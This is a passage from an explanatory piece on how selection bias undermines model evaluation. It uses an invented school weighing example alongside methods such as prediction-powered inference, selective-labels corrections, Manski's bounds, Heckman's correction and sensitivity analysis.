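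Goldman and Tsotsos also allow exceptions, which makes their position closer to the textbooks' than their subtitle, "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images", suggests. They accept scores from random samples. Their example is all the X-rays that one hospital takes in a year, provided that next year's are similar and nobody extends the result to other hospitals without further assumptions. They limit their argument to uses where someone must show that the failure rate is below some threshold.

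They propose judging a model by how it reaches its decisions. This could reveal that a ship detector responds to water rather than ships. It would not reveal the bias in the school's data, because anyone can read the teacher's formula and it looks sensible.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) supports the other side of the dispute with measurements from more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern neural networks. Each model was tested on held-out data from the training source and on data from elsewhere. When the two scores were plotted against each other on a suitably stretched scale, the models usually lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the new scores for a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Training a model on more images from the same source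 raised both scores but kept them on the same line.

This is good evidence that the held-out score is useful for choosing between models, but a developer can't use that score alone to predict how accurate the chosen model will be elsewhere. The line usually lies well below the one where the two scores are equal, and somebody has to test at least a few models on labelled new data to find out how far below. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the order of the models hardly changed, but all of them lost more than ten points. Goldman and Tsotsos are concerned with a model's actual error and Miller and colleagues mostly with the ranking, so both can be right.

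The ranking of models can also change on new data. Miller and colleagues describe a task in which models look for breast cancer cells in images of tissue. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so conditions change from one hospital to another. Models that were right about 95% of the time on slides from familiar hospitals were right between about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and 95% of the time on slides from a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, though training on artificially varied images reduced it. The pattern was also looser for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. Among models trained only on such photographs, the line accounted for 54% of the variation, and models that had first learned from ImageNet followed a different line. Some artificial changes, such as adding random noise to the images, also broke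 the pattern. Based on a simple mathematical model, the researchers suspect that whether the pattern holds depends largely on whether the change alters how the inputs vary together.

In the 2026 study, the second version of Epic's model beat the first at all four health systems, although each version's AUC varied a good deal from place to place. The hospitals had adjusted only the second version to their own patients, which made a consistent ranking more likely.

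In most of Miller and colleagues' comparisons, the models had learned from the same source. Comparing scores means little when models learned from different sources and each is tested on held-out data from its own. The Caltech-101 classifier, for example, scored very well on its own dataset but poorly on others. Even when models share a test, the ranking can be wrong. In the invented school, the held-out score ranks the teacher's line above the true one, which somebody might have found at a similar school where every child was weighed. Adding a memoriser that stores one volunteer for each height shows which comparisons are safe.

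| Model | RMSE on held-out volunteers | RMSE on the whole school | Average signed error on the whole school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 9.90 kg | 10.01 kg | +1.47 kg |
| Teacher's line | 7.00 kg | 7.15 kg | +1.47 kg |
| True line | 7.15 kg | 7.00 kg | 0 kg |

The held-out test correctly ranks the teacher's line above the memoriser. Both models were fitted to the volunteers' data, and both are slightly less accurate on the whole school, but their order stays the same, as Miller and colleagues' results would lead us to expect. A teacher who relies on held-out scores can therefore safely reject the memoriser, but will also reject any model that corrects for the children who did not volunteer.

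## What does a proper check on new data involve?

To find the error in the line, the school has to weigh some of the children who stayed away. The new children must enter the data in a different way from the old ones. Dockès and colleagues warn that datasets collected independently can share a recruitment bias. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, for example, every research team will probably have too few of them. A model can pass a test on another team's data and still be wrong about the patients neither team recruited.

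### Which children to weigh

The school has four main options. This table shows the average signed error each would give in the invented school, ignoring chance variation. The true figure is +1.47 kg.

| New data | Average signed error found |
|---|---|
| Later volunteers at the same school | 0 kg |
| Volunteers at a similar school | 0 kg |
| An opt-out round in which 86% take part | about +1.0 kg |
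| A random sample in which every child is weighed | +1.47 kg |

Inviting volunteers a second time can reveal a mistake in the spreadsheet or an unlucky first sample, but it repeats the bias. Volunteers at another school are a somewhat harder test because the staff, scales and neighbourhood are different. But the line will again look accurate if families there decide whether to take part in the same way. If they decide differently, the error will change, and the teacher won't know which school's volunteers were more typical.

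An opt-out round, like the one in Victoria, includes the children whose parents never answer letters. The 1.0 kg figure comes from Meng's formula, using Victoria's participation rate and assuming that the correlation between weight and taking part stays at −0.16. The children in the round would then still be 0.44 kg lighter for their height than the whole school, so the check would not detect that 0.44 kg of the error.

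For a random sample, the school draws names by lot from the full register, so a child's weight cannot affect whether they are chosen. However, the draw only determines whom the nurse asks. If the nurse draws 180 names, sends those families the original letter and waits, about 66 children will come. They will be volunteers like the ones in the spreadsheet, so the check will miss the model's error. The nurse also has to follow up the other 114, perhaps by phoning the parents, offering another day or weighing the child in private.

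### How many children, and which number to look at

Suppose the nurse does get every child in the random sample onto the scales. The average signed error of n children has a standard error of 7/√n kg. Researchers often plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real error, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. For this, the real error must be at least 2.80 standard errors. A result counts as a detection if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and another 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of getting that far. So

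2.80 × 7/√n = 1.47, which gives n = (2.80 × 7/1.47)² ≈ 178.

In a school of 1,000 pupils, about 150 would do, because the sample would include a good part of the school.

The same calculation for the RMSE uses squared errors. Their average is 49 for the volunteers and 51.16 for the whole school, a difference of only 2.16. But squared errors vary enormously between children, with a standard deviation of about 69.3, so

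n = (2.80 × 69.3/2.16)² ≈ 8,070.

Even this assumes that the teacher knows the volunteers' RMSE exactly. With 368 volunteers, the held-out fifth is 74 children. An RMSE from so few is typically off by nearly 0.6 kg, about four times the rise the teacher is looking for.

| Quantity | Value for volunteers | Value for the whole school | Random children needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | 0 kg | +1.47 kg | about 180 |
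| Share above 45 kg at 140 cm | 5.1% | 7.7% | about 640 of that height |
| RMSE | 7.00 kg | 7.15 kg | about 8,000 |

A teacher who weighs 180 random children and looks only at the RMSE will almost certainly conclude that the model is fine. With the same 180 weights, the teacher would probably find the problem by averaging the errors without squaring them.

Errors can also cancel in the overall average. If the line is 1.5 kg too low for girls and 1.5 kg too high for boys, the average signed error in a mixed school is about zero. The teacher should therefore also average the errors separately for girls and boys, and for short and tall children. This takes more children, about 180 per group to detect an error of 1.47 kg within each of two groups and about 360 per group to show that the groups' errors differ by that much. It is also best to choose the groups in advance, because testing ten separate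 groups at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Weighing only the missing children

The school already knows what the volunteers weigh, so it doesn't need to weigh them again. Hyllienmark and Strandell (2026), in *Model Assisted Data Integration*, describe a method for this situation. Both work at Statistics Sweden, the national statistical office, which wants to make use of incomplete data sources without inheriting their bias. Applied to the school, their estimate of the pupils' total weight has three parts:

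- the recorded weights of the volunteers;
- the model's predictions for all the other children;
- a correction for the errors in those predictions, which the school estimates by weighing a random sample of the other children.

The third part makes the estimate right on average no matter why the volunteers came forward, even if it was because of their weight. But the method requires the school to weigh every child in that random sample.

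This approach also makes the error easier to detect. Among the children who did not volunteer, the teacher's line is about 2.33 kg too low, and their residuals have a standard deviation of about 6.9 kg. The school therefore needs

(2.80 × 6.9/2.33)² ≈ 69

of them. A random sample of 178 from the whole school would have included about 112 children who had not volunteered, so the nurse also has fewer reluctant families to persuade.

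Hyllienmark and Strandell tested the method on the incomes of 9,838 people from a Swedish tax register. They put 70% of the people in the incomplete source and made those with high incomes more likely to be in it, so that the average income was about 350,000 kronor in the source and 207,000 outside it. They then estimated the total income of all 9,838. With a sample of 25 of the missing people, the method's typical error was about 0.5% of the total. An ordinary random sample of 800 from the whole population, with a standard regression adjustment, had a typical error of 0.6%. The school could not expect such a large gain, because ten of the twelve inputs in the Swedish model were related to taxes, which are a much better guide to income than height is to weight.

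### Combining a small random sample with a large biased one

Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) is a more general version of this idea, designed for researchers who have many predictions of unknown quality and a few trustworthy measurements. Suppose a hundred schools like the invented one have 100,000 pupils between them and know every pupil's height. The average height is 140 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm. The schools want to know the pupils' average weight, which is really 35 kg.

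1. The teacher uses the line to predict every pupil's weight. The average prediction is 33.53 kg.
2. The schools draw 180 pupils at random and weigh them all.
3. The teacher subtracts each of these pupils' predicted weight from the actual weight and averages the differences. Apart from luck, the result is +1.47 kg. (Angelopoulos and colleagues subtract the other way round and call the result the rectifier.)
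4. Adding this to the average prediction gives 33.53 + 1.47 = 35.00 kg.
5. The 95% margin of error combines the luck in both samples:

1.96 × √(variance of the errors/180 + variance of the predictions/100,000) = 1.96 × √(49/180 + 24/100,000) ≈ 1.02 kg.

Both simpler alternatives are worse. If the teacher treated the predictions as real weights, the result would be 33.53 kg with a margin of 0.03 kg, which is very precise but wrong. If the teacher ignored the predictions and averaged the 180 weights, the result would be off only by chance, but the margin would be 1.25 kg. To reduce the margin to 1.02 kg without predictions, the schools would have to weigh 268 pupils. Using the biased predictions therefore saves them from weighing about 90 children. The saving is modest because height explains only about a third of the variation in weight.

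The bias in the line does no harm here, because the third step measures it and the fourth removes it. A less biased model would narrow the margin only if its errors also varied less from child to child.

The method helps less with the line itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to regression, but because the teacher's predictions already lie on a straight line, the corrected line is practically the same as one fitted to the 180 random children alone. The volunteers are useful only if the teacher assumes that they give the right slope, as they do in the invented school. The teacher then needs the random sample only to estimate how far to move the line up or down, with a standard error of about 0.5 kg. Without that assumption, the corrected line is typically off by 0.5 kg at 140 cm and by 0.9 kg at 150 cm.

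Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages, under the name "difference estimator". Their paper extended it to many other quantities and allowed predictions from any machine-learning model. Several later papers deal with the method's weaknesses.

Poor predictions can make the original method less precise than the small sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a tuning weight, λ:

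estimate = λ × average prediction + average of (actual − λ × predicted) in the random sample.

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the predictions. The software chooses λ from the data, so useless predictions get a weight near zero. Very small samples still carry some risk. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predictions help only if their correlation with the true values is higher than about 1/√(n − 2), at least for data that follow a bell curve. With 180 children the threshold is 0.07, and the teacher's predictions pass it with a correlation of about 0.57.

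A more serious mistake is to use the same children to fit the model and to correct it. The memoriser makes no errors on the children it has stored, so a correction based on them would be zero. Song and colleagues tested this with house prices, using 1,000 measured cases for both training and correction. For three of the four quantities they estimated, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. The effect is tiny for a straight line fitted to hundreds of children, but a flexible model needs a random sample that excludes its training data or a method that rotates the children between fitting and correction. Hyllienmark and Strandell's approach avoids the problem because none of the children in the random sample were volunteers.

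Finally, somebody has to weigh the children in the random sample. Some methods combine a volunteer sample with a random sample that lacks the outcome. *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random* (2026) describes one common approach, in which researchers fit a model to the volunteers and use it to fill in the missing outcomes in the random sample. As the title indicates, such methods assume that values are missing at random. At the school, this approach would mean drawing 180 children by lot, measuring their height and calculating their weight from the teacher's line. The calculated weights would be 1.47 kg too low on average, like the line's other predictions.

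### How often researchers make such checks

Lawrence and Bacila (2025) and seven colleagues systematically reviewed models that predict the height or weight of fetuses, infants and children. They found 64 papers published in 2022, with 180 newly developed models, and assessed 61 validations. Thirty-seven of the papers developed models but included no validation that the reviewers could assess. The other 27 (42%) contained a validation.

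The kind of check the school needs appears in at most that 42% of papers, because a validation can also use volunteers. The reviewers judged that participant selection created a high risk of bias in 54% of the developed models and 64% of the validations, so the new data were no more reliable in this respect than the original data. In 61% of the validations, the analysis left out, or probably left out, some of the people who had enrolled.

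The review rated every model as having a high risk of bias. A single serious weakness is enough for that rating, and all of the models had faults in their statistical analysis. The rating also doesn't measure how wrong the predictions were. But even without the analysis faults, 87% of the developed models and 74% of the validations would have been rated high-risk for some other reason.

The validations were also poorly suited to finding an error like the teacher's. Their median sample size was 374 people. A random sample of that size from the invented school would be more than enough to detect an average signed error of 1.47 kg, but the RMSE would have to rise from 7.0 to about 7.7 kg before researchers could expect to notice. Of the validations, 52% reported only discrimination, using measures like the AUC that depend only on how the model ranks people and would stay the same if every prediction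 were 1.47 kg too low. Only 16% also reported calibration, which compares predicted values with actual ones and could have revealed such an error.

Outside researchers often can't do the check either, because only 29% of the developed models came with an equation or code that would let them test the model.

Current guidelines for medical prediction models ask about most of these points. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, give a checklist of 27 items that a paper should report. Among other things, researchers should:

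- describe how representative their data are, separately for development and evaluation;
- explain how the two sets of data differ;
- justify the sample size;
- give results for important subgroups;
- discuss limitations such as a non-representative sample.

According to the guideline's glossary, evaluation data should also represent the people on whom the model will be used. But the checklist covers reporting, not how to build or test a model. The teacher could satisfy the item on representativeness by writing that 36.8% of the children took part and that nobody knows how the others differ. This would warn readers but would not correct any predictions.

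*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging the quality of such studies. One of its questions is whether the inclusion and exclusion of participants "result in a representative dataset". The school's spreadsheet would probably fail on that question. However, the tool defines external validation as testing a model on participants whose data were not used to develop it, so a second session with new volunteers at the same school would count. Even when a model has passed external validation, readers still need to find out how the new participants came to be in the data.

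### Cost, consent and the children who still refuse

Weighing 70 or 180 children takes little time, and most of the expense is in reaching the families who did not answer. Measuring people on a national scale costs much more. Oster's *Where Does Data Come From?* describes how the United States measures obesity. Each year a national health survey randomly chooses 15 counties, then households and people within them, and sends mobile examination units to measure about 5,000 people. A developer whose model already has a good held-out score may see little reason to pay for a test that could only make the model look worse.

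To sample only the missing children, the school must match the spreadsheet to its register, which it cannot do if the nurse promised anonymity and recorded no names. The school can still draw a random sample of all its pupils, but it cannot exclude the children whose data the teacher used to fit the model.

Consent sets a firmer limit, because repeatedly asking a family that has refused would start to undermine the idea that taking part is voluntary. The nurse can reasonably ask again if a family never answered, since the letter may have been lost. The nurse can also make it easier to agree, for example by weighing children in private and not telling them the result, but some will still refuse.

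Many people can decline to take part even in a well-organised survey. According to Oster, only about half the people contacted by the American survey agree to take part, and slightly fewer agree to the physical examination. More educated and richer people are more likely to agree. The survey's statisticians can adjust for characteristics like these, but not for ones they haven't recorded. Oster illustrates this with a reader who joined a British health study and noticed that most of the other participants seemed to own a fitness watch.

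Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this problem either. In another experiment with the house prices, Song and colleagues made expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as others to enter the small measured sample. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the ordinary analysis that ignores the predictions, and the bias generally grew with stronger selection.

For the invented school, suppose follow-up persuades 80% of the random sample to take part, and the correlation between weight and taking part stays at −0.16. The children the nurse weighs are then on average 0.56 kg lighter for their height than the whole school, so the measured error is 0.91 kg instead of 1.47 kg. Detecting it takes about 460 measured children, instead of about 180 if nobody refused. The check would still show that the line is too low, and raising the line by 0.91 kg would remove more than half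 of the error.

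## What can be concluded when nobody knows the right answer for the whole population?

Some families will refuse to have their children weighed, however hard the nurse tries. The teacher then has to decide what to conclude about those children, which depends partly on why their weights are missing.

### Unmeasured, unobservable and disputed answers

A child who stays away from the scales still has a weight, and anyone with the family's consent could measure it in a minute.

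Lenders have a harder problem because they cannot observe whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide on very small loans. The company's records came from human loan officers. If the model would have turned down someone an officer accepted, D'Amour could look up whether that person repaid, but if it would have accepted someone an officer turned down, there had been no loan and so no repayment record to check.

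People sometimes disagree about the right answer. Suppose the school's model has to predict which children should see a dietitian. Two nurses who know a child's exact height and weight may still answer differently, and the wording of the question matters too. *Judging facts, judging norms* reports that people label cases differently when asked whether the facts named in a rule are present than when asked whether somebody broke the rule. Weighing more children can't settle this kind of disagreement. The school first has to decide whose judgement counts, as do companies that train language models on human judgements.

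An unmeasured outcome can become unobservable. If doctors send a patient home without testing for a heart attack, it may be impossible to find out a year later whether the patient had one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart, traces this problem to work on "verification bias" by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they chose to examine further, a test can look better or worse than it is.

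### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the lender's problem its usual name. Labels are selective when an earlier human decision determines which outcomes appear in the data. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Judges also notice things that aren't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so the defendants they release may be safer than defendants with the same record whom they jail.

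Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return to court. To compare a model with the strict judge, researchers use the model to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and remove the riskiest 20, which also leaves 70. All 70 were released, so the court knows whether each returned. If only 8 failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and nobody had to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. But the comparison leaves out the ten defendants the lenient judge jailed, some of whom the model might have released.

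De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here, even when the data include everything the judge knew. If judges jail every defendant of a certain kind, the data contain no outcomes for that kind, so there is nobody to give a larger multiplier to. They propose that where experts nearly always decide alike, a developer can treat their decision as the right answer. This works only if the experts are right.

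Lenders have long tried to guess which rejected applicants would have repaid and to add the guesses to the training data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) finds that this can improve a model only modestly. Correcting the evaluation was more useful, raising profit by an estimated 8% when the lender used the corrected figures to decide how many applicants to accept. A lender can also accept a few applicants at random whom it would normally reject, and see whether they repay. The defaults cost money, and a court could hardly do the same with defendants it considers dangerous.

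Without such an experiment, the lender can still work out a range for the default rate. Suppose an AI system would accept 620 applicants. Loan officers accepted 500 of them, of whom 50 defaulted, and rejected the other 120. If the system had made the decisions, between 50 and 170 of its 620 borrowers would have defaulted, or 8% to 27%. The width of the range depends on how many people the officers rejected and the system would accept. A system that mostly agrees with the officers is therefore easy to evaluate, but there is less reason to want it. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows the range with a randomised trial of two lending policies, since each policy can reveal outcomes the other would have hidden.

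Researchers need stronger assumptions to get a single figure instead of a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded characteristics, and that every kind of person has some chance of having their outcome recorded. The first assumption fails if the judge acted on something relevant that isn't in the file.

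### Manski's bounds

The range for the loans is an example of a general method. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, reviews this approach, which he began to develop for missing data in 1989. It starts from an identity:

overweight share = (share measured × overweight share among measured children) + (share unmeasured × overweight share among unmeasured children).

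Only the last quantity is unknown, and it must be between 0% and 100%. Putting in those two values gives the lowest and highest rates that fit the data.

In Victoria's opt-in round, Strugnell and colleagues obtained heights and weights for 813 of 2,357 eligible children, or 34.5%. Of these, 32.4% were overweight or obese. So

lowest rate = 0.345 × 32.4% ≈ 11.2%

highest rate = 11.2% + 65.5% = 76.7%.

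In the opt-out round they measured 2,419 of 2,959 children, or 81.8%, and 37.8% of those were overweight or obese:

lowest rate = 0.818 × 37.8% ≈ 30.9%

highest rate = 30.9% + 18.2% = 49.1%.

The width of each range equals the share of children who were not measured, so a larger sample would not narrow it if that share stayed the same.

These ranges cover only the schools that agreed to take part, which were 38 of the 156 invited in the first year and 47 of 147 in the second. If the other schools were about the same size, the measured share of all the children falls to about 8% and 26%. The ranges then become 3% to 94% for opt-in and 10% to 84% for opt-out.

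Average weight is even harder to bound because it has no natural upper limit, so the teacher has to supply one. In the invented school, volunteers who are 140 cm tall weigh 33.5 kg on average. If the teacher is sure only that the other children of that height average between 25 and 60 kg, the true average could be anything from 28 to 50 kg, a range too wide to be useful.

A weak assumption can sometimes make a wide range useful. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) studied the first weeks of the pandemic, when Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. They assumed that people who got a test were infected at least as often as those who didn't, since clinics mostly tested people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. They also allowed for tests that missed infections. Under these assumptions, the infection rate in Illinois was between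 0.1% and 51.7%. That range is wide, but for Italy the same approach gave a death rate among infected people of at most 8.6%, well below the 12.5% rate among confirmed cases.

The equivalent assumption for Victoria is that unmeasured children are overweight at least as often as measured ones. It raises the lower limit to 32.4% for opt-in and 37.8% for opt-out. Most of the evidence on school weighings supports the assumption, but boys in Victoria's major cities may be an exception.

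Lowering the upper limit takes another assumption. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) does this for COVID-19 by limiting how selective testing can be. For the opt-in round, we could assume that overweight children were at least half as likely to take part as the others. In the extreme case, each measured overweight child then stands for twice as many children as any other measured child, and the rate is

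(2 × 32.4) / (2 × 32.4 + 67.6) ≈ 48.9%.

This upper limit is almost the same as the one the opt-out round gives without any assumption. In Victoria, measuring more children lowered the limit about as much as making a fairly strong assumption about the missing ones.

### Reweighting by known characteristics

The most common correction is to use multipliers to match the sample to the population on characteristics the researcher knows. In the sports club example, half the pupils but two thirds of the volunteers are members, who weigh 2 kg less than average for their height (the others weigh 2 kg more). If the school knows how many members there are, the teacher can give each measured member a multiplier of (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75 and each non-member (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5. The average residual becomes

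(2/3) × 0.75 × (−2) + (1/3) × 1.5 × 2 = 0 kg,

and the error of 0.67 kg is gone.

This works only if the volunteers in each group are typical of their group. If heavy members also avoid the scales, the error within the club remains. *All polls are models now* (Morris, 2026) describes a Wisconsin primary election in which one pollster's raw interviews missed the margin between the candidates by about 24 points. Morris reweighted the same interviews to match the kind of people who vote in August primaries, according to the official voter file, and the error fell to about 10 points. An error of that size would still be enough to get the winner wrong in many elections.

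Dominitz and Manski (2024) point out in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that reweighting can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the volunteers include too many club members, which lowers the average by 0.67 kg, but heavy children, whether or not they belong to a club, are more likely to volunteer, which raises it by 0.67 kg. The two errors happen to cancel, so the raw average is right. Correcting only for club membership makes it 0.67 kg too high.

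Very large multipliers cause another problem because they let one child noticeably change the average residual. Suppose the children in one class have only a 2% chance of coming, compared with 36.8% for the whole school. Any child from that class who comes gets a multiplier of 0.368/0.02 = 18.4. If that child is 10 kg heavier than expected, he or she alone raises the average residual of 368 volunteers by 18.4 × 10/368 = 0.5 kg.

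*Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias* (Kouw, Krijthe and Loog, 2017) examines this effect when reweighted held-out scores are used to choose a model's settings. In the simulated samples with the most uneven multipliers, the chosen models were clearly worse. Capping the multipliers would add its own bias, so Kouw and colleagues instead use the fact that the multipliers should average 1. If they average more than 1 in a sample, the reweighted error is probably too high, and the method subtracts the likely excess. This correction made the choice of model much more stable, but it relies on covariate shift, so it wouldn't help with children who stay away because of their weight.

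### Heckman's correction

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction for selection on the outcome. At the school, it treats each family as having a certain willingness to take part, and the child comes if that willingness is above a threshold. It then assumes that willingness and the child's residual together follow a two-way bell curve with correlation ρ. Under this assumption,

average residual of the children who come = ρ × σ × λ.

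Here σ is the standard deviation of the residuals in the whole school, and λ depends only on the share of children who come. λ is the height of the standard bell curve at the threshold, divided by that share. It is large when few children come and falls to zero when everyone does.

The teacher can calculate λ but doesn't know ρ. To find ρ, the teacher needs something that affects whether families agree to take part but has nothing to do with weight. Reminders sent to a random half of the families are ideal. Suppose σ is 7 kg, ρ is −0.2, and reminders double participation.

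| Group | Share who come | λ | Average residual of those who come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 25% | 1.27 | −1.78 kg |
| Letter and reminders | 50% | 0.80 | −1.12 kg |
| Everyone | 100% | 0 | 0 kg |

The teacher doesn't know the true line, so can't calculate the residuals in the last column, but can compare the two groups. At the same height, children in the reminder group are 0.66 kg heavier than those in the letter group. Dividing this by the difference in λ gives 0.66/0.47 ≈ 1.4 kg per unit of λ. λ is a further 0.80 lower for the whole school than for the reminder group, so the true line should be 0.80 × 1.4 ≈ 1.12 kg above the reminder group's line.

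Without the reminders, λ would be the same for every child in this school, and the teacher couldn't separate its effect from the constant in the line. In other datasets, participation varies with the recorded inputs, and software will produce a correction even without anything like a reminder, but that correction depends heavily on the assumed shapes of the curves.

Even with reminders, the method needs a lot of data. In a school of 1,000, the difference of 0.66 kg has a standard error of about 0.77 kg. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 10,600 pupils. The random sample in the previous section needed only about 180 children, though the nurse had to weigh all of them.

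The bell-curve assumption can also fail badly. In the original invented school, each extra kilogram lowers a child's chance of coming by about 3%. If reminders double every child's chance, the mix of children who come stays the same, and those with and without reminders both average 1.47 kg below the true line. The teacher finds no difference between the groups, concludes there is no selection, and leaves the line 1.47 kg too low. This happens even though the reminders were assigned at random and had no effect on weight.

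Researchers have used this method in surveys of American professors. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) describes a survey that randomly offered some professors a lottery for a gift card, some a vote on which charities would get a donation, some both and some neither. It also randomised the reminders. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), the response rate was 1.9% without incentives or reminders and roughly 4.5% with the most incentives and reminders. This is good evidence that the incentives worked, but more than 95% of professors still didn't answer. In Heckman's terms, λ fell from about 2.4 to 2.1, and the correction has to extrapolate from 2.1 to zero, a distance more than six times the range covered by the data.

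Random reminders can also narrow Manski's bounds, without assuming a bell curve. Two groups drawn by lot have the same true rate apart from chance, so the rate must lie within both groups' ranges. In Manski's example, the patients of three doctors are assumed to have the same chance of survival. The data allow a range of 40% to 70% for the first doctor, 20% to 60% for the second, and 50% to 100% for the third. Only 50% to 60% fits all three. The first doctor's range is the narrowest, but leaving it out wouldn't change this result. The method doesn't help in Victoria, because the opt-out range lies entirely inside the opt-in range.

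### Sensitivity analysis

Instead of estimating how the absent children differ, the teacher can try several possibilities and see how much the answer changes. In the invented school, about 37% of the children take part and 63% don't. Therefore

true average = participants' average + 0.63 × gap,

where the gap is how much heavier the absent children are than participants of the same height. Each extra kilogram in the gap raises the true average by 0.63 kg. The table applies this to children of 140 cm and assumes that the absent children's weights scatter by the same 7 kg.

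| Assumed gap | True average at 140 cm | Share above 45 kg |
|---|---|---|
| −1 kg | 32.9 kg | 4.2% |
| 0 kg | 33.5 kg | 5.1% |
| 1 kg | 34.2 kg | 6.1% |
| 2 kg | 34.8 kg | 7.4% |
| 3 kg | 35.4 kg | 9.0% |
| 5 kg | 36.7 kg | 13.1% |

The teacher can't tell from the spreadsheet which row is closest to the truth (the real gap is 2.33 kg), but can look for the size of gap at which a decision would change. Suppose the dietitian has time for 7% of the children of this height. That is enough only if the gap is below about 1.7 kg.

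*Sensitivity to missing data assumptions* (2013) recommends reporting such a turning point so that readers can judge whether selection that strong is plausible. It uses a scale from 0, where the missing values have the same distribution as the recorded ones, to 1, where they could be anything. On this scale, a gap of 1.7 kg is about 0.1, so a small departure from "missing at random" is enough to change the dietitian's plans.

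We have to use data from other schools to judge whether 1.7 kg is plausible. If Victoria's opt-out sample is close to the truth, the overall difference of 0.7 kg between the rounds implies a gap of roughly 0.7/0.655 ≈ 1.1 kg between absent children and participants. The gap is about 2.6 kg for grade 4 girls and slightly negative for boys in the major cities. These figures are rough because they compare children of the same age instead of the same height. They suggest that a range from −1 to 3 kg is reasonable, and that the dietitian may well run out of time.

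The weight gap between absent children and participants may vary with height. If absent children are 1 kg heavier at 120 cm but 4 kg heavier at 150 cm, the true line is higher and steeper than the one fitted to participants. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) develops measures for this kind of error and tests them on two datasets that can be checked against outside figures.

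Manski and Molinari object to the way researchers often practise sensitivity analysis. An analyst tries three or four strong assumptions, gets an exact answer from each, and presents those answers as the range of possibilities, even though none of the assumptions may be realistic. The table avoids this problem only if the teacher has a reason for where it starts and stops.

### A wide range or a single estimate?

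Manski wants researchers to begin with the widest range and narrow it only with assumptions they can defend. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained". He thinks the assumption that data are "missing at random" is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. He thinks researchers rely on it because journals and the public reward definite answers. He argues that people who disagree about the missing data can still agree on a range that rests on weak assumptions.

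The main objection is that the range is often too wide to use. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey, in a review of Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour, suggested calculating the worst error that non-response could cause. Cochran later decided that these values were too large to be useful. Dominitz and Manski give an example. In mid-2024, a *New York Times* poll made about 190,000 phone calls and reached about 1.4% of the voters it tried to call. Of those who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% preferred Trump, with a usual margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't answer, Dominitz and Manski's result is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points, which excludes almost no possible value.

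Past polls have also been far more accurate than this range suggests. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a series on a Columbia University blog, discusses a study by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues of 4,221 polls before 608 American state-level elections. The typical error was about twice what the reported margins implied. In presidential elections from 2000 to 2012, the error shared by the polls for a given contest averaged only about 1 point. Someone who knows this record and still reports a margin of 49 points is leaving out useful information.

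But a good record applies only to similar surveys. Raphael Nishimura, a reader of the blog, objected that doubling the margin makes little sense as a general rule, because bias doesn't shrink as a sample grows. One of the study's authors agreed. The next post in *Survey Statistics* uses Meng's formula to show that the right multiple can be huge for large volunteer samples. For the Facebook vaccination survey, doubling the simple margin of error gives about 0.4 points, but the estimate was off by 17 points.

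Dominitz and Manski also give a narrower range, which depends on an assumption about the people who didn't answer. If support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower among them than among those who did answer, the estimate of his support is 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. (This margin is the square root of the largest possible average squared error, so it isn't directly comparable with the usual margin of error.) Even this fairly mild assumption turns a clear lead for Trump into a tie.

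Their choice of a single estimate is less convincing. They recommend the midpoint of the range because it minimizes the largest possible error. For Victoria's opt-in round, the midpoint is 44%. The opt-out figure of 37.8% is probably about right. If so, the midpoint is 6 points too high, which is slightly worse than the uncorrected figure of 32.4%, which is 5 points too low.

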